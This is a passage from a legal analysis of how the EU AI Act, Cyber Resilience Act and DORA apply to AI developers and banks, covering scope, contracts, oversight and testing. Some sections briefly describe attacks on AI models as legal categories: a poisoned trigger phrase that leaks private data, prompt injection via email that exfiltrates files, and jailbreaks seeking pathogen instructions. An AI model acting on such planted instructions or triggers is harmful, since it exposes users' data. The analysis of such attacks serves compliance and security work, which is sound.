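Attacks on the model itself make up most of what remains. Examples in Article 15 include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and inputs designed to make a model err. DORA requires the bank to protect the integrity of its data, which is a convincing reason to think it already covers poisoning. The case is weaker for an applicant who words an application so that the tool overrates them, because nobody has broken into a system, the stored data is intact and the service is running normally.

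No provision treats the bank's compliance with DORA as compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act. But under Article 17, a bank that follows the financial-sector rules on internal governance counts as having met most of the duty to run a quality management system.

The answer changes if a software company builds the loan tool and sells it to banks as an installed product. DORA's technology-risk rules do not bind that company, but the CRA does, and Article 12 of the CRA connects it to the AI Act. Graux and colleagues explain that the tool counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity (the manufacturer's formal statement that the product complies) demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The bank cannot rely on this provision for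 a tool that it built only for itself, since it puts no product on the market.

DORA's rules on protecting systems and detecting attacks look as relevant to the Californian developer's security duty under Article 55 of the AI Act as they did to the bank's. But the row fails the first test, because those rules bind financial firms and the developer is not one. The bank may pass some of DORA's demands on to the developer by contract, but this indirect cover would concern only the service that this bank buys and would normally end with the contract. Article 12 of the CRA does not help either, because it applies to the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems and does not change the duties in Article 55.

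### Mappings between whole laws

In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the rules for bank supervision across the EU, made a much larger comparison of the same kind. It compared the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems with EU banking and payments law, looking at credit scoring. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025), the EBA reported the outcome in a letter of 21 November to John Berrigan and Roberto Viola, who led the Commission's departments for financial services and for digital policy. The letter's annex identifies the banking and payments obligations related to the high-risk requirements, including those for which the AI Act offers banks no derogation or other synergy like the shortcut in Article 17.

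The EBA found no significant contradictions, which suggests that banks can follow both sets of rules at once. This is a weaker result than finding that one set of rules covers the duties in the other. Two laws can also be free of contradictions because they have little to do with each other, as with food-safety law and the AI Act.

The exercise did not examine the duties of general-purpose model developers in Articles 53 and 55. It covers companies subject to banking law, so the question of who must act, which determines the result in the developer's row, hardly comes up. A developer can still use the annex to see what its banking customers must demonstrate, and therefore what they are likely to ask for.

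Graux and colleagues covered many more laws, but DORA was outside their scope. The European Parliament's industry committee had asked them how the AI Act interacts with other EU digital legislation, and whether overlaps and inconsistencies hold back European AI companies. They analysed the legislation and reviewed the literature. They label each of the 28 rows in their annex as an overlap, a gap or an inconsistency, except for two rows that they label as both an overlap and a gap.

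Only four of the 28 rows concern cybersecurity laws. Two cover NIS2, one covers the CRA, and one covers the Cybersecurity Act, a 2019 law that provides for EU-wide security certificates. All four compare these laws with the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems and have the label "overlap".

For Graux and colleagues, an overlap is mainly a burden, because the company has to satisfy both laws, as an energy company under NIS2 does when it uses a high-risk AI system. A reader looking for coverage could easily misread "overlap" to mean that one law already includes what the other requires.

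The label "gap" is also misleading in places. One row is labelled a gap because the AI Act lets companies try out AI systems in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, without relaxing data protection law there. The problem in that case is a lack of coordination between two laws that both apply, not a missing duty.

Laws can also overlap when meeting one creates a presumption of meeting part of another. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk AI system with a suitable certificate under the Cybersecurity Act meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Graux and colleagues note that no certification scheme for AI systems existed when they wrote, so companies could not use this route. They also doubt that it would appeal to companies, since a certificate would cover only one of the AI Act's requirements and the company would still need the wider conformity assessment.

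The study does include some duties for general-purpose models. Article 55 appears in two rows, both comparing it with the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. One row, on risk management, matters to very large platforms or search engines that also supply a general-purpose model, since they may have to assess risks under both laws. No row compares Article 55 with the CRA or NIS2, but the annex lists only the main points of contact between the laws, so this doesn't show that they are unrelated.

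In their recommendations, Graux and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might consider a carve-out from the AI Act for companies that deploy AI in highly regulated industries, like the one that financial firms have from NIS2 under DORA. Such a change could give the Frankfurt bank an exemption that it now lacks, but it would not help the developer.

### Mappings that start from a system or product

Other researchers start with something a company has built and ask which laws apply to it. Nannini and colleagues do this for AI agents, sorting them into nine categories and listing what each kind does, which other systems it connects to and which laws this triggers. A customer-service agent triggers the AI Act's transparency rules, and also data protection law if customers' questions and orders contain personal data. A recruitment agent that ranks CVs is a high-risk AI system. A coding agent can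 trigger the CRA if its code ends up in a product.

On this account, the rules that apply to an agent depend on the area it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. Its internal design matters much less, because most agents have similar designs. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise companies to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory would fit well into the first step of the method above. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

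Some of their sources were provisional. They used working drafts of technical standards from January 2026. Most of these were confidential, so they could describe them only by their general scope. They also used the November 2025 proposals for the Digital Omnibus, before the EU adopted the final text.

Nannini and colleagues write for companies that build agents, not for model developers. A developer that sells its own agent can use their table for the agent, but not to find out which of its model duties another law covers. A list of triggers can also be incomplete. The row for finance and accounting agents lists data protection law, the high-risk rules on creditworthiness and the EU law on investment services, but not DORA, perhaps because companies of every kind use accounting software. A bank that bought such an agent would still have to manage it under DORA.

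In *Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross-regulation in EU legislation*, Canavese, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) compare the AI Act, the CRA, NIS2, the Cybersecurity Act and the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers wireless devices, from a software engineer's point of view. They apply these laws to an AI-enabled power plant, a drone delivery service and a system that helps doctors make decisions. They find that several laws often govern the same system, so companies should build legal requirements into the design from the start instead of checking for compliance at the end. One of them works at Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company.

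In the power plant example, each law applies to a different party. The plant's operator has to follow NIS2. The AI that balances the load on the grid is a high-risk system under the AI Act, which places duties on its provider. The manufacturers of the plant's routers and controllers have to follow the CRA. NIS2 also requires the operator to check the security of its suppliers, and Canavese and colleagues expect national regulators to demand certified products, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to obtain certificates. NIS2 therefore indirectly covers suppliers outside the financial sector. A developer whose model became part of such a plant might come under similar pressure.

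Canavese and colleagues mention general-purpose models only in passing and do not include DORA. They also describe the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems as delegated to the CRA. This overstates the CRA's role, because a system can rely on Article 12 of the CRA only if it is also a product and meets the conditions described above.

The most detailed mapping of a product that contains a language model comes from CYBERFORT, an open-source tool that Kekatos and colleagues built with EU funding to help small companies prepare for the CRA. It divides the CRA into 42 objectives. For each objective, the company records the product risks involved, the safeguards and policies that address them, and the evidence it has. The company can save work by using the same evidence for several laws, even where none of them covers another. For example, a single penetration test can count towards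 the CRA, NIS2 and a security standard.

The only case study completed so far is on the Cypriot monitoring software, made by Clone Systems. The software's AI component uses Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, to read security alerts and choose how to respond. Clone Systems linked 27 of the 42 objectives to at least one safeguard, and the tool flagged the other 15 as gaps. Here, "covered" means that the company has a safeguard for that part of the CRA, not that a second law covers it. Many of the problems the team found were in the paperwork, such as a working safeguard with no approved policy behind it.

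These numbers are hard to generalise. Clone Systems also develops CYBERFORT, so it tested its own tool on its own product, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not independent evidence of the tool's effectiveness. Three other companies are running pilots. Koutidis and colleagues add that matching safeguards to CRA objectives shows preparedness but does not guarantee conformity.

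Three established methods for finding security threats did not cover risks from the AI component such as unsafe autonomous actions or gradual changes in the model's behaviour. The team therefore added ten safeguards for AI from the Secure Controls Framework. As evidence, it collected logs of the AI's decisions, records of human approval, a test of the kill switch and a plan for undoing the AI's actions.

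The team then linked these AI risks to a CRA requirement that Koutidis and colleagues shorten to "minimise negative impact". The full requirement concerns a product's negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. An AI component that flooded a network with traffic could breach this requirement, but one that dismissed a real attack as harmless probably would not, though that is also unsafe. The shortened label therefore makes the CRA appear to cover much more AI safety than it does.

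The case study does not examine the duties of general-purpose model developers. Clone Systems is a product manufacturer, and its mapping treats the language model as a supplied component, like operating-system packages and software libraries. Phi-4 is also far too small to count as a model with systemic risk, so Article 55 would not apply to it. A frontier developer can still learn from the study what a customer may need if it builds the developer's model into a product. Koutidis and colleagues recorded a separate support period for the AI component and kept its model card, a short document describing the model, as evidence. Such a customer would probably ask the developer for the model card and a commitment to support the model for a stated period.

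## How far does the Cyber Resilience Act reach an AI model?

The CRA applies only to products, so whether it covers an AI model depends first on what the developer supplies. Under the law, a "product with digital elements" can be software or hardware, and any "remote data processing solutions" that belong to it count as part of it. The definition, as given in SpringLex's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024), also includes components that a company puts on the market separately. Remote processing matters more for AI than for most software because the model usually runs on the developer's servers, even when the customer installs an application.

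Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* sets out three conditions that remote processing must meet to count as part of a product: it happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or took responsibility for its development. The second condition is not limited to core functions. The law refers to "one of its functions", and SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* reads the Commission's final guidance as including functions outside the core. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) is therefore too narrow when it describes the condition as processing essential to the product's core functions. An accounting program with an optional AI assistant could bring the assistant's servers into scope if the program's maker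 also developed the assistant.

The Commission published this guidance on 27 July 2026. It runs to more than 80 pages, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, and contains 67 practical examples. It is not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively. But national authorities are expected to treat it as their reference point, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Commission plans separate guidance on how the CRA relates to the AI Act, so for now, applying the general rules to AI models takes some interpretation.

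### The CRA and the four ways of supply

A model that customers only access over the internet is normally outside the CRA. The Commission's test is whether the user obtains the software and operates it on their own side, as with a phone app or browser extension. A web application that people use only through a browser does not meet this test unless it supports the functions of a product. When the Frankfurt bank sends requests to the Californian developer's programming interface, it receives answers but no software, so the CRA does not apply to that service.

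This is also true if another company builds a desktop program on the developer's model. That company is the program's manufacturer, but it did not develop the model. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued for much the same line in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), which leaves out general-purpose cloud services not developed for a particular product. The CRA then reaches the model's developer only indirectly, for example through a contract in which the program's manufacturer asks for information about vulnerabilities.

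The position changes when the developer sells its own installed application, which is clearly a product. The model behind it is probably part of that product, because recital 11 describes almost the same case, a mobile app that needs a programming interface provided through a service the manufacturer developed. If the developer uses the same servers for its website, people who use the model in a browser may also benefit from the CRA's protections, although the website itself is not covered.

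Under Recital 11, the CRA's requirements for remote processing do not include measures to manage risks to the manufacturer's networks and information systems as a whole. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission also excludes internal systems such as those for human resources, for building and testing software, and for distributing security updates. A cluster of computers for training models looks like another internal system, though this is an inference. If so, the CRA would cover the servers that answer the application's requests but not the training cluster, which may hold a copy of the same weights.

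Downloadable weights are the hardest case. Article 3 of the CRA (as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu) defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads to run the model, so on a narrow reading they are data. But the CRA also covers separately supplied components, and recital 9 lists files among the ways products can be logically connected. Developers also usually publish weights together with code for loading and running the model. That code is software on any reading, and a court might treat the whole package as one product.

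Even if weights count as software, the CRA covers them only when they are supplied commercially. Charging for the download is clearly commercial. Many developers publish weights for free, and whether that counts as commercial depends partly on whether the release is free and open-source software. To qualify, the release must have publicly available source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Many open-weight models may not qualify because their licences restrict some uses or the developer keeps the training code private. It is also unclear what the "source code" of a set of weights would be.

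For software that does pass the test, the Commission does not normally treat a free release as placed on the market, even if the company sells an almost identical paid version. The company then has only the lighter duties of an "open-source software steward" for the free version. But a free release counts if the company uses it to monetise other products or services. A developer that gives away a model's weights and sells access to the same model on its own servers could fit either description. It is also slightly unclear how paid support affects a free release. Recital 15 mentions support priced above cost as a possible sign of commercial activity. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, offering optional support is not enough on its own.

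A model that is not open source under the CRA gets none of these concessions, and intending to make money from it indirectly may be enough to bring it into scope. A model offered free of charge under a restrictive licence could therefore fall under the CRA when a fully open one would not. The AI Act withdraws its open-source exemption from models with systemic risk. The CRA has no such rule, and a model's capabilities don't affect whether it is covered, so the CRA may not apply to some of the most capable open models at all.

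| Way of supply | Does the CRA apply? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's servers, accessed through a browser or programming interface | Normally not | Clear from the guidance and recital 12 |
| The developer's own installed application | Yes | Clear from the law |
| Model on the developer's servers that this application needs | Probably | Interpretation, with strong support in recital 11 |
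| Downloadable weights | Only if they are software and the supply is commercial | Unsettled on both points |
| Model used only inside the company | No | Clear, because no product reaches the market |

### What the developer must do for a product in scope

Suppose the Californian developer sells its desktop assistant in the EU after the CRA's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. It must first assess the cybersecurity risks, taking account of the assistant's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use. It may not judge those risks against its own tolerance, its commercial strategy or the cost of reducing them. The assistant's cybersecurity must be appropriate to the risks, and if the available measures are not enough, the developer may have to change the design, remove a function or narrow the intended purpose.

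In this respect the CRA is stricter than the Code of Practice, which lets a developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the CRA covers a different kind of risk, "cybersecurity risk", which is the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident that compromises data or services. The result of the risk assessment would not normally change if the assistant could help someone make a biological weapon.

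Annex I lists the requirements in two parts. Part I covers the properties of the product, and most of its requirements apply only where the risk assessment shows that they are relevant. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) begins Part I with the general rule that a product's cybersecurity must be appropriate to the risks. It then lists the requirements that depend on the risk assessment, starting with a ban on selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must have secure default settings, keep out unauthorised users, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and keep its essential functions available during an attack. It must also limit the data it processes and the interfaces it exposes to attackers. For a desktop assistant, secure defaults might mean that it cannot open the user's files or run commands until the user allows it.

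Part II covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*). The developer must list the product's components in a software bill of materials, fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about those it has fixed, and give outsiders a way to report new ones. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), the bill of materials serves only to handle vulnerabilities. It therefore does not replace the AI Act's documentation of how the developer trained and evaluated the model.

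Part II also requires the manufacturer to test its product regularly and to check whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests. This could be a lot of work if the product is an AI assistant, because people keep finding new ways to trick language models.

The developer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Developers often replace their models much sooner. They should still be able to support an installed application, because they can put a new model behind it. Downloadable weights would be harder to support, if the CRA covers them, because the developer cannot change copies that customers already hold and may have stopped working on the model long before the five years are over.

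If an update, such as replacing the model, is a "substantial modification", the CRA treats the result as a new product that needs a new conformity assessment, although the developer need not repeat tests for parts that did not change. Addleshaw Goddard explains that an update can qualify if it changes the product's purpose beyond what the manufacturer foresaw, or adds risks missing from the original assessment, for example by altering data flows or opening new external interfaces. An update that lets a chat assistant control the user's browser would probably qualify, but a more accurate model with the same permissions might not.

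The same rule affects applications released before December 2027. A version of software counts as placed on the market when the company first supplies it, and later versions count as new only if they are substantial modifications. A desktop assistant released in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from Annex I as long as it receives only minor updates. AI developers often add functions, so this exemption may not last long.

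CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* describes three product tiers that determine how strict the conformity assessment is. For most software, the manufacturer checks its own product. "Important" products, such as operating systems, browsers and password managers, face stricter procedures, as do the few "critical" ones. The tier depends only on the product's core functionality, not on how capable its AI model is. A desktop assistant that can open web pages would probably stay in the lowest tier, while a web browser with the same assistant built in would count as important.

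### Which weaknesses of AI models are vulnerabilities?

Article 3 defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, which covers more than programming errors. A recital on high-risk AI systems names data poisoning and adversarial attacks as vulnerabilities specific to AI. This suggests that the term can include flaws in a model's learned behaviour, at least in products that the CRA covers.

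Poisoned training data fits the definition of a vulnerability fairly well. Suppose an attacker plants documents in the data that make the assistant reveal private information whenever it reads a certain phrase. The finished product has a flaw that the attacker can exploit. A developer that knows about the flaw may not sell the product, and one that finds out later must fix it. The fix could involve retraining the model or filtering its inputs, since there is no faulty line of code to replace. But the rule covers only known vulnerabilities, and such hidden behaviour can be difficult to find.

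Manipulated inputs need to be separated by who is attacking whom. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI assistant follows them when it reads the text. If the assistant then sends the user's files to the attacker, that is an ordinary security breach, and the weakness that allowed it seems to count as a vulnerability under the Act.

In a jailbreak, the user persuades the model to ignore its restrictions, for example to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The better reading is that most jailbreaks of this kind are outside the CRA. The requirements in Annex I concern protecting the product, its data and connected services, and here the user had permission to use the assistant, nobody's data leaked and the service kept working. Such a jailbreak arguably also exploits a vulnerability, because EU law defines a cyber threat to include events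 that could harm users of a system and "other persons", but the threat still has to be a cyber threat. A jailbreak that made the assistant reveal another customer's data would fall within the CRA.

A weakness that lets someone steal the weights may be a vulnerability, though the theft itself is not. If a flaw in the assistant's server software lets an attacker copy the model, the flaw is in the product's remote processing and the developer must fix it. If an employee copies the weights from the training cluster, the CRA probably does not apply, because the cluster is not part of the product. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, copying them is the intended use and does not indicate a vulnerability.

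MLex's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* reports that the people drafting the guidance on the CRA and the AI Act listed definitions, scope and overlapping security duties as open questions. Until the Commission answers them, a careful mapping would mark prompt injection and poisoning as probable vulnerabilities and most jailbreaks as probably excluded.

### Article 12 and high-risk systems

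Article 12 of the CRA is the only provision relevant here that lets compliance with one of the two laws count towards the other. A high-risk AI system that is also a product under the CRA, such as the loan tool, can meet the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 by meeting the CRA's requirements. A secure loan tool may still misjudge applicants, and Article 12 does not cover the rest of Article 15, so the manufacturer must show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

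Article 12 also coordinates the conformity assessments under the two laws. A manufacturer normally follows the AI Act's procedure for both. But where the AI Act would let the manufacturer assess itself, some important and critical products must still go through the CRA's own procedure for the cybersecurity requirements. Graux and colleagues say the alignment is only partial and leaves room for uncertainty about interpretation.

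None of this helps a developer comply with Article 55, because the AI Act classifies high-risk systems and models with systemic risk independently. A recruitment tool can be a high-risk system even if it runs on a small model that poses no systemic risk, and a frontier model can pose systemic risk without being part of any high-risk system.

A high-risk use does not extend Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act to the model either. If the Californian developer sold its own recruitment program, complying with the Cyber Resilience Act could, under Article 12, count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act for that program. The developer would still have to protect the underlying model and its physical infrastructure under Article 55 of the AI Act.

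### Standards for the two laws

Standards could eventually make the comparison more precise by detailing what the broad requirements mean. In February 2025 the Commission asked the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write standards for the CRA. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It contains general principles for managing a product's cybersecurity from design to decommissioning, including its remote processing where relevant. More than 30 others are in preparation.

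Many of these concern particular types of product, such as routers and browsers. A general AI assistant does not clearly belong to any of the types the Commission mentions. In June 2026 the Commission told its expert group that it was preparing a second request, for products outside the lists of important and critical ones. That request could be more useful to AI developers, because most of their applications are not on those lists.

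Following a CRA standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal. The Commission had cited none by 27 July 2026.

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing separate standards for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues used drafts from this programme in their study of AI agents. A manufacturer that wants to rely on Article 12 of the CRA may need both sets of standards, because its CRA declaration of conformity must show the level of protection that the AI Act requires.

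There appears to be no official mapping between the two sets of standards yet. ENISA's 2024 mapping links the CRA to existing technical standards, not to the AI Act. The Commission's planned guidance will probably come closest. Work on it began in November 2025 with a joint meeting of the CRA expert group and the AI Board, and by May 2026 it included draft questions and answers on security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting. The Commission aimed to adopt it by the end of 2026, together with guidance on the CRA and DORA. Neither the guidance nor the Commission's FAQs would bind a court, and the Commission told participants who asked about the guidance's status that the two have, in principle, equal authority.

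### Grading the CRA against the eleven duties

The grades below are for a developer that has systemic-risk duties and also sells an installed application using its model. Of the clear cases, this is the one where the CRA covers the most. If the developer supplies the model only over the internet or uses it only internally, every row is a gap in the CRA. If a customer builds a product around the developer's downloadable weights, the customer has to check the security of the weights and report vulnerabilities to whoever maintains them, which indirectly covers parts of duties 2 and 9.

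A duty counts as partly covered only if the CRA requires some of the same work, directed at a harm that the AI Act duty also addresses. Risk assessment counts as a gap even though both laws require one, because a developer could complete the CRA's assessment without considering any of the four risks in the Code. "Gap" here means that the CRA does not cover the duty, though another law may.

| No. | Duty under the AI Act | Nearest CRA requirement | Grade |
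|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical documentation | Documentation of the product's design, security and risk assessment | Partial cover; little on the model's training or evaluation |
| 2 | Customer information | Instructions on secure use, the support period and known security risks | Partial cover; little on the model's capabilities and limits |
| 3 | Notification and model report | None; the manufacturer declares conformity but does not report the model's risks to the AI Office | Gap |
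| 4 | Safety framework | Processes for handling vulnerabilities | Gap |
| 5 | Risk assessment | Assessment of cybersecurity risks to the product | Gap |
| 6 | Model evaluation | Regular security tests | Gap; prompt-injection tests may serve as evidence for a small part |
| 7 | Release decision | Ban on selling a product with inadequate cybersecurity | Gap; dangerous capabilities do not count |
| 8 | Safety mitigations | Measures against attacks on the product | Gap; most refusals of dangerous requests are outside the CRA |
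| 9 | Model security | Access control, confidentiality and integrity for the application and its remote processing | Partial cover; training clusters and other internal systems are probably excluded |
| 10 | Incident reporting | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Partial cover; different recipients, and no reports of harm without a security problem |
| 11 | Internal responsibility | None for systemic risk | Gap |

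## How far does DORA reach the company behind an AI model?

DORA's main rules bind only financial firms, so they usually reach a developer through its contract with a bank or insurer. Direct oversight is possible only for suppliers that the European financial supervisory authorities designate as critical. By early December 2026 they had not designated any specialist AI developer, though officials thought some were likely to qualify.

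A bank that buys a service remains fully responsible for complying with DORA, according to Article 28 in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Under *Regulation EU 2022/2554*, its board is ultimately responsible for technology risk. The bank must also record which of its processes depend on outside suppliers, and reassess its risks whenever it makes a major change to its systems. Connecting its customer service to an AI model would probably count as a major change.

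### The contract between the bank and the developer

If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the bank appears to be buying an ICT service, so the contract must meet Articles 28 to 30 of DORA. The contract must contain more if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose disruption would materially harm the bank's finances or the continuity of its services, or whose poor performance would materially impair its compliance with financial law. A model that summarises internal meetings is unlikely to qualify, but one that helps assess every loan application might. The bank decides this for each use, so two banks can buy the same model on different terms.

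Before signing, the bank must investigate the developer, look for conflicts of interest and check that the developer follows appropriate information security standards. For a critical or important function, it must also consider how easily it could replace the developer and whether it already relies heavily on the same company. It then records the contract in a register that its supervisor can inspect.

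The contract must be a single written document that clearly allocates each side's rights and obligations, as the text in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) requires. The main terms are:

| Subject | Every contract for an ICT service | Extra terms for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Description of the service, service levels, and the countries where the developer provides it and processes data | Precise performance targets |
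| Security | Protection of the bank's data | Tested contingency plans, and participation in the bank's penetration tests |
| Access and audit | Cooperation with the bank's supervisors | Rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisors |
| Incidents | Help for the bank, free or at a price agreed in advance | Notice of anything that could materially affect the service |
| Subcontracting | No general rule | Whether the developer may subcontract, and on what conditions |
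| Exit | Termination rights and return of the bank's data | A transition period in which the developer keeps providing the service |

The audit rights are broad, but they exist to let the bank monitor the service. An auditor could ask who has access to the servers and how the developer would restore them after a fire. Article 30 does not require the contract to give the bank access to the developer's biological-weapons evaluations, and a bank would have little reason to negotiate for it. If an inspection could affect the developer's other customers, the bank and the developer may agree on another form of assurance.

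The exit terms may matter more for AI than for most software, because developers often retire models and a loan tool the bank has tested on one model may behave differently on the next. A transition period gives the bank time to test the replacement, but it does not require the developer to show that either model is safe.

Banks may ask for more than Article 30 requires. In *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the law firm Goodwin, which advises technology suppliers, expects banks to ask developers about their governance of model development and about their models' limitations and failure modes. The answers would overlap with the information that the AI Act requires developers to give their customers. A developer that refused to answer might lose the sale, but it would not be breaking DORA.

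Some suppliers prepare for these demands. Eurofi's *Cyber resilience first lessons from DORA and emerging priorities* (2025) describes one that put the core terms of Article 30 into all its contracts and mapped its services and internal controls to DORA. A developer could do the same to save time with its banking customers. The mapping would show how the developer meets the banks' demands under DORA, but not whether it meets its own duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

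### Models bought through a cloud company

A bank can also buy access to a developer's model from a cloud company, and its contract is then with the cloud company. If the cloud company forwards the bank's requests to the developer's servers, the developer is a subcontractor. DORA includes subcontractors in its definition of third-party risk, and for critical or important functions the bank must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor. The developer's obligations then depend on which ones the cloud company passes on in its contract with the developer.

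The cloud company may instead run a copy of the model on its own servers. It then provides the service itself, while the developer licenses the software to it and may do nothing further for the bank. In this case, DORA's contract terms might not apply to the developer at all, but the bank would still depend on the developer for corrections and new versions. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that financial firms must consider such dependencies even when their immediate contract is with another supplier.

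### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Three authorities share the oversight of critical suppliers: the EBA for banking, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for financial markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority for insurers and pension funds. According to CeFPro Connect, a site for financial risk professionals, they designate suppliers using four criteria: how far a large failure at the supplier would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, how much the sector relies on it, and how hard it would be to replace. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began the designation process by collecting data from financial firms' registers of contracts.

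The third criterion also counts reliance through subcontractors, so a developer that sells mainly through cloud companies could qualify. However, the authorities might find this reliance hard to see if the registers name only the cloud companies.

The authorities published the first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. It includes cloud, data-centre and network providers as well as suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg are on the list (FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA*). Oversight has been fully operational since January 2026, according to a contribution in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

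Anthropic and OpenAI were not on DORA's list of designated suppliers in early December 2026, Business Quarter reported after a conference in Paris on 2 December. Officials there said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation, so a developer would not have to wait for the authorities to act.

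A supplier that the authorities propose to designate as critical has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. The exemptions, such as the one for companies that serve only their own group, would not help the Californian developer. If designated, it would have to set up an EU subsidiary within twelve months, or European financial firms would no longer be allowed to use its services.

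The Lead Overseer assesses how well a critical supplier manages the technology risks it may pose to financial firms. The assessment includes the security and continuity of the supplier's services, the physical protection of its data centres, its governance, its testing and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. The Lead Overseer can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations.

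The recommendations are not binding. A supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them or explain why not, and the overseer can make an unsatisfactory answer public. The supplier faces fines only if it withholds information, obstructs an inspection or does not report what it has done about the recommendations. These fines can reach 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service. The Commission's powers under the AI Act are more direct, since it can order the developer itself to restrict or recall a model.

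Oversight is also weaker outside the EU, where regulators can inspect a supplier's premises only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object. In January 2026, Clancy and Pielichata reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though DORA's third-party list includes some EU subsidiaries. A Californian developer with a small European office would raise the same problem.

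Google, Amazon and Microsoft are on the list of critical suppliers and also develop their own models. If Google's cloud arm sells Gemini models to banks, the Lead Overseer can examine how it secures that service and keeps it running. The designation does not extend DORA to the training of Gemini or the decision to release it. A developer does not become a critical supplier just by renting servers from one of these companies.

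### Resilience testing and model evaluation

DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. They choose suitable methods, such as vulnerability scans, source code reviews and simulated outages. Firms selected by their supervisors must also carry out threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years.

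A threat-led test begins with research into who might attack the bank and how. Testers then use those attackers' methods against the bank's live systems, usually without the defending staff knowing. Afterwards, the bank must fix the weaknesses and document the results for its supervisor. If the test covers a function that uses the Californian developer's model, the bank must get the developer to take part. Where testing could harm the developer's other customers, the developer can arrange for an outside tester to run a pooled test for several financial firms.

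The AI Act's model evaluations also include adversarial testing, which people in both cybersecurity and AI call "red teaming". But the developer's tests examine what the model does for a user who already has access. A bank could pass its penetration test even if the model it uses readily finds flaws in other people's software or explains how to grow a pathogen.

The timing also differs, because a threat-led penetration test runs on live systems, after the bank has put the model into use, while the developer has to evaluate the model before release. The test could still provide some useful evidence. For example, testers might hide instructions in a customer's email and get the bank's AI assistant to send them account data. The developer could use that finding when it evaluates how its model handles hostile inputs.

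### Rules that spare financial firms double work

The AI Act has several special rules for financial firms, all of them about high-risk AI systems. Under Article 17, complying with the sector's internal governance rules counts as having most of a quality management system, but the bank still needs risk management, monitoring after release and serious incident reporting for its loan tool. Under Article 26, a deployer that follows the governance rules is treated as monitoring the tool's operation. The bank can also keep the tool's technical documentation and logs with the records it already keeps under financial law.

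These rules refer to financial services law in general and do not name DORA, but they probably rely on it in part, because DORA requires an internal governance and control framework for technology risk. A bank that both builds and uses a loan tool benefits from the rules in both roles. The AI model's developer does not benefit, because it is not a financial institution and the rules do not cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Even a bank that trained its own frontier model would have to meet Article 55 in full.

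DORA takes precedence over NIS2 for financial firms because it is the more specific law. The Frankfurt bank therefore follows DORA's rules on risk management and incident reporting instead of NIS2's, though it remains part of the NIS2 arrangements for sharing information about threats.

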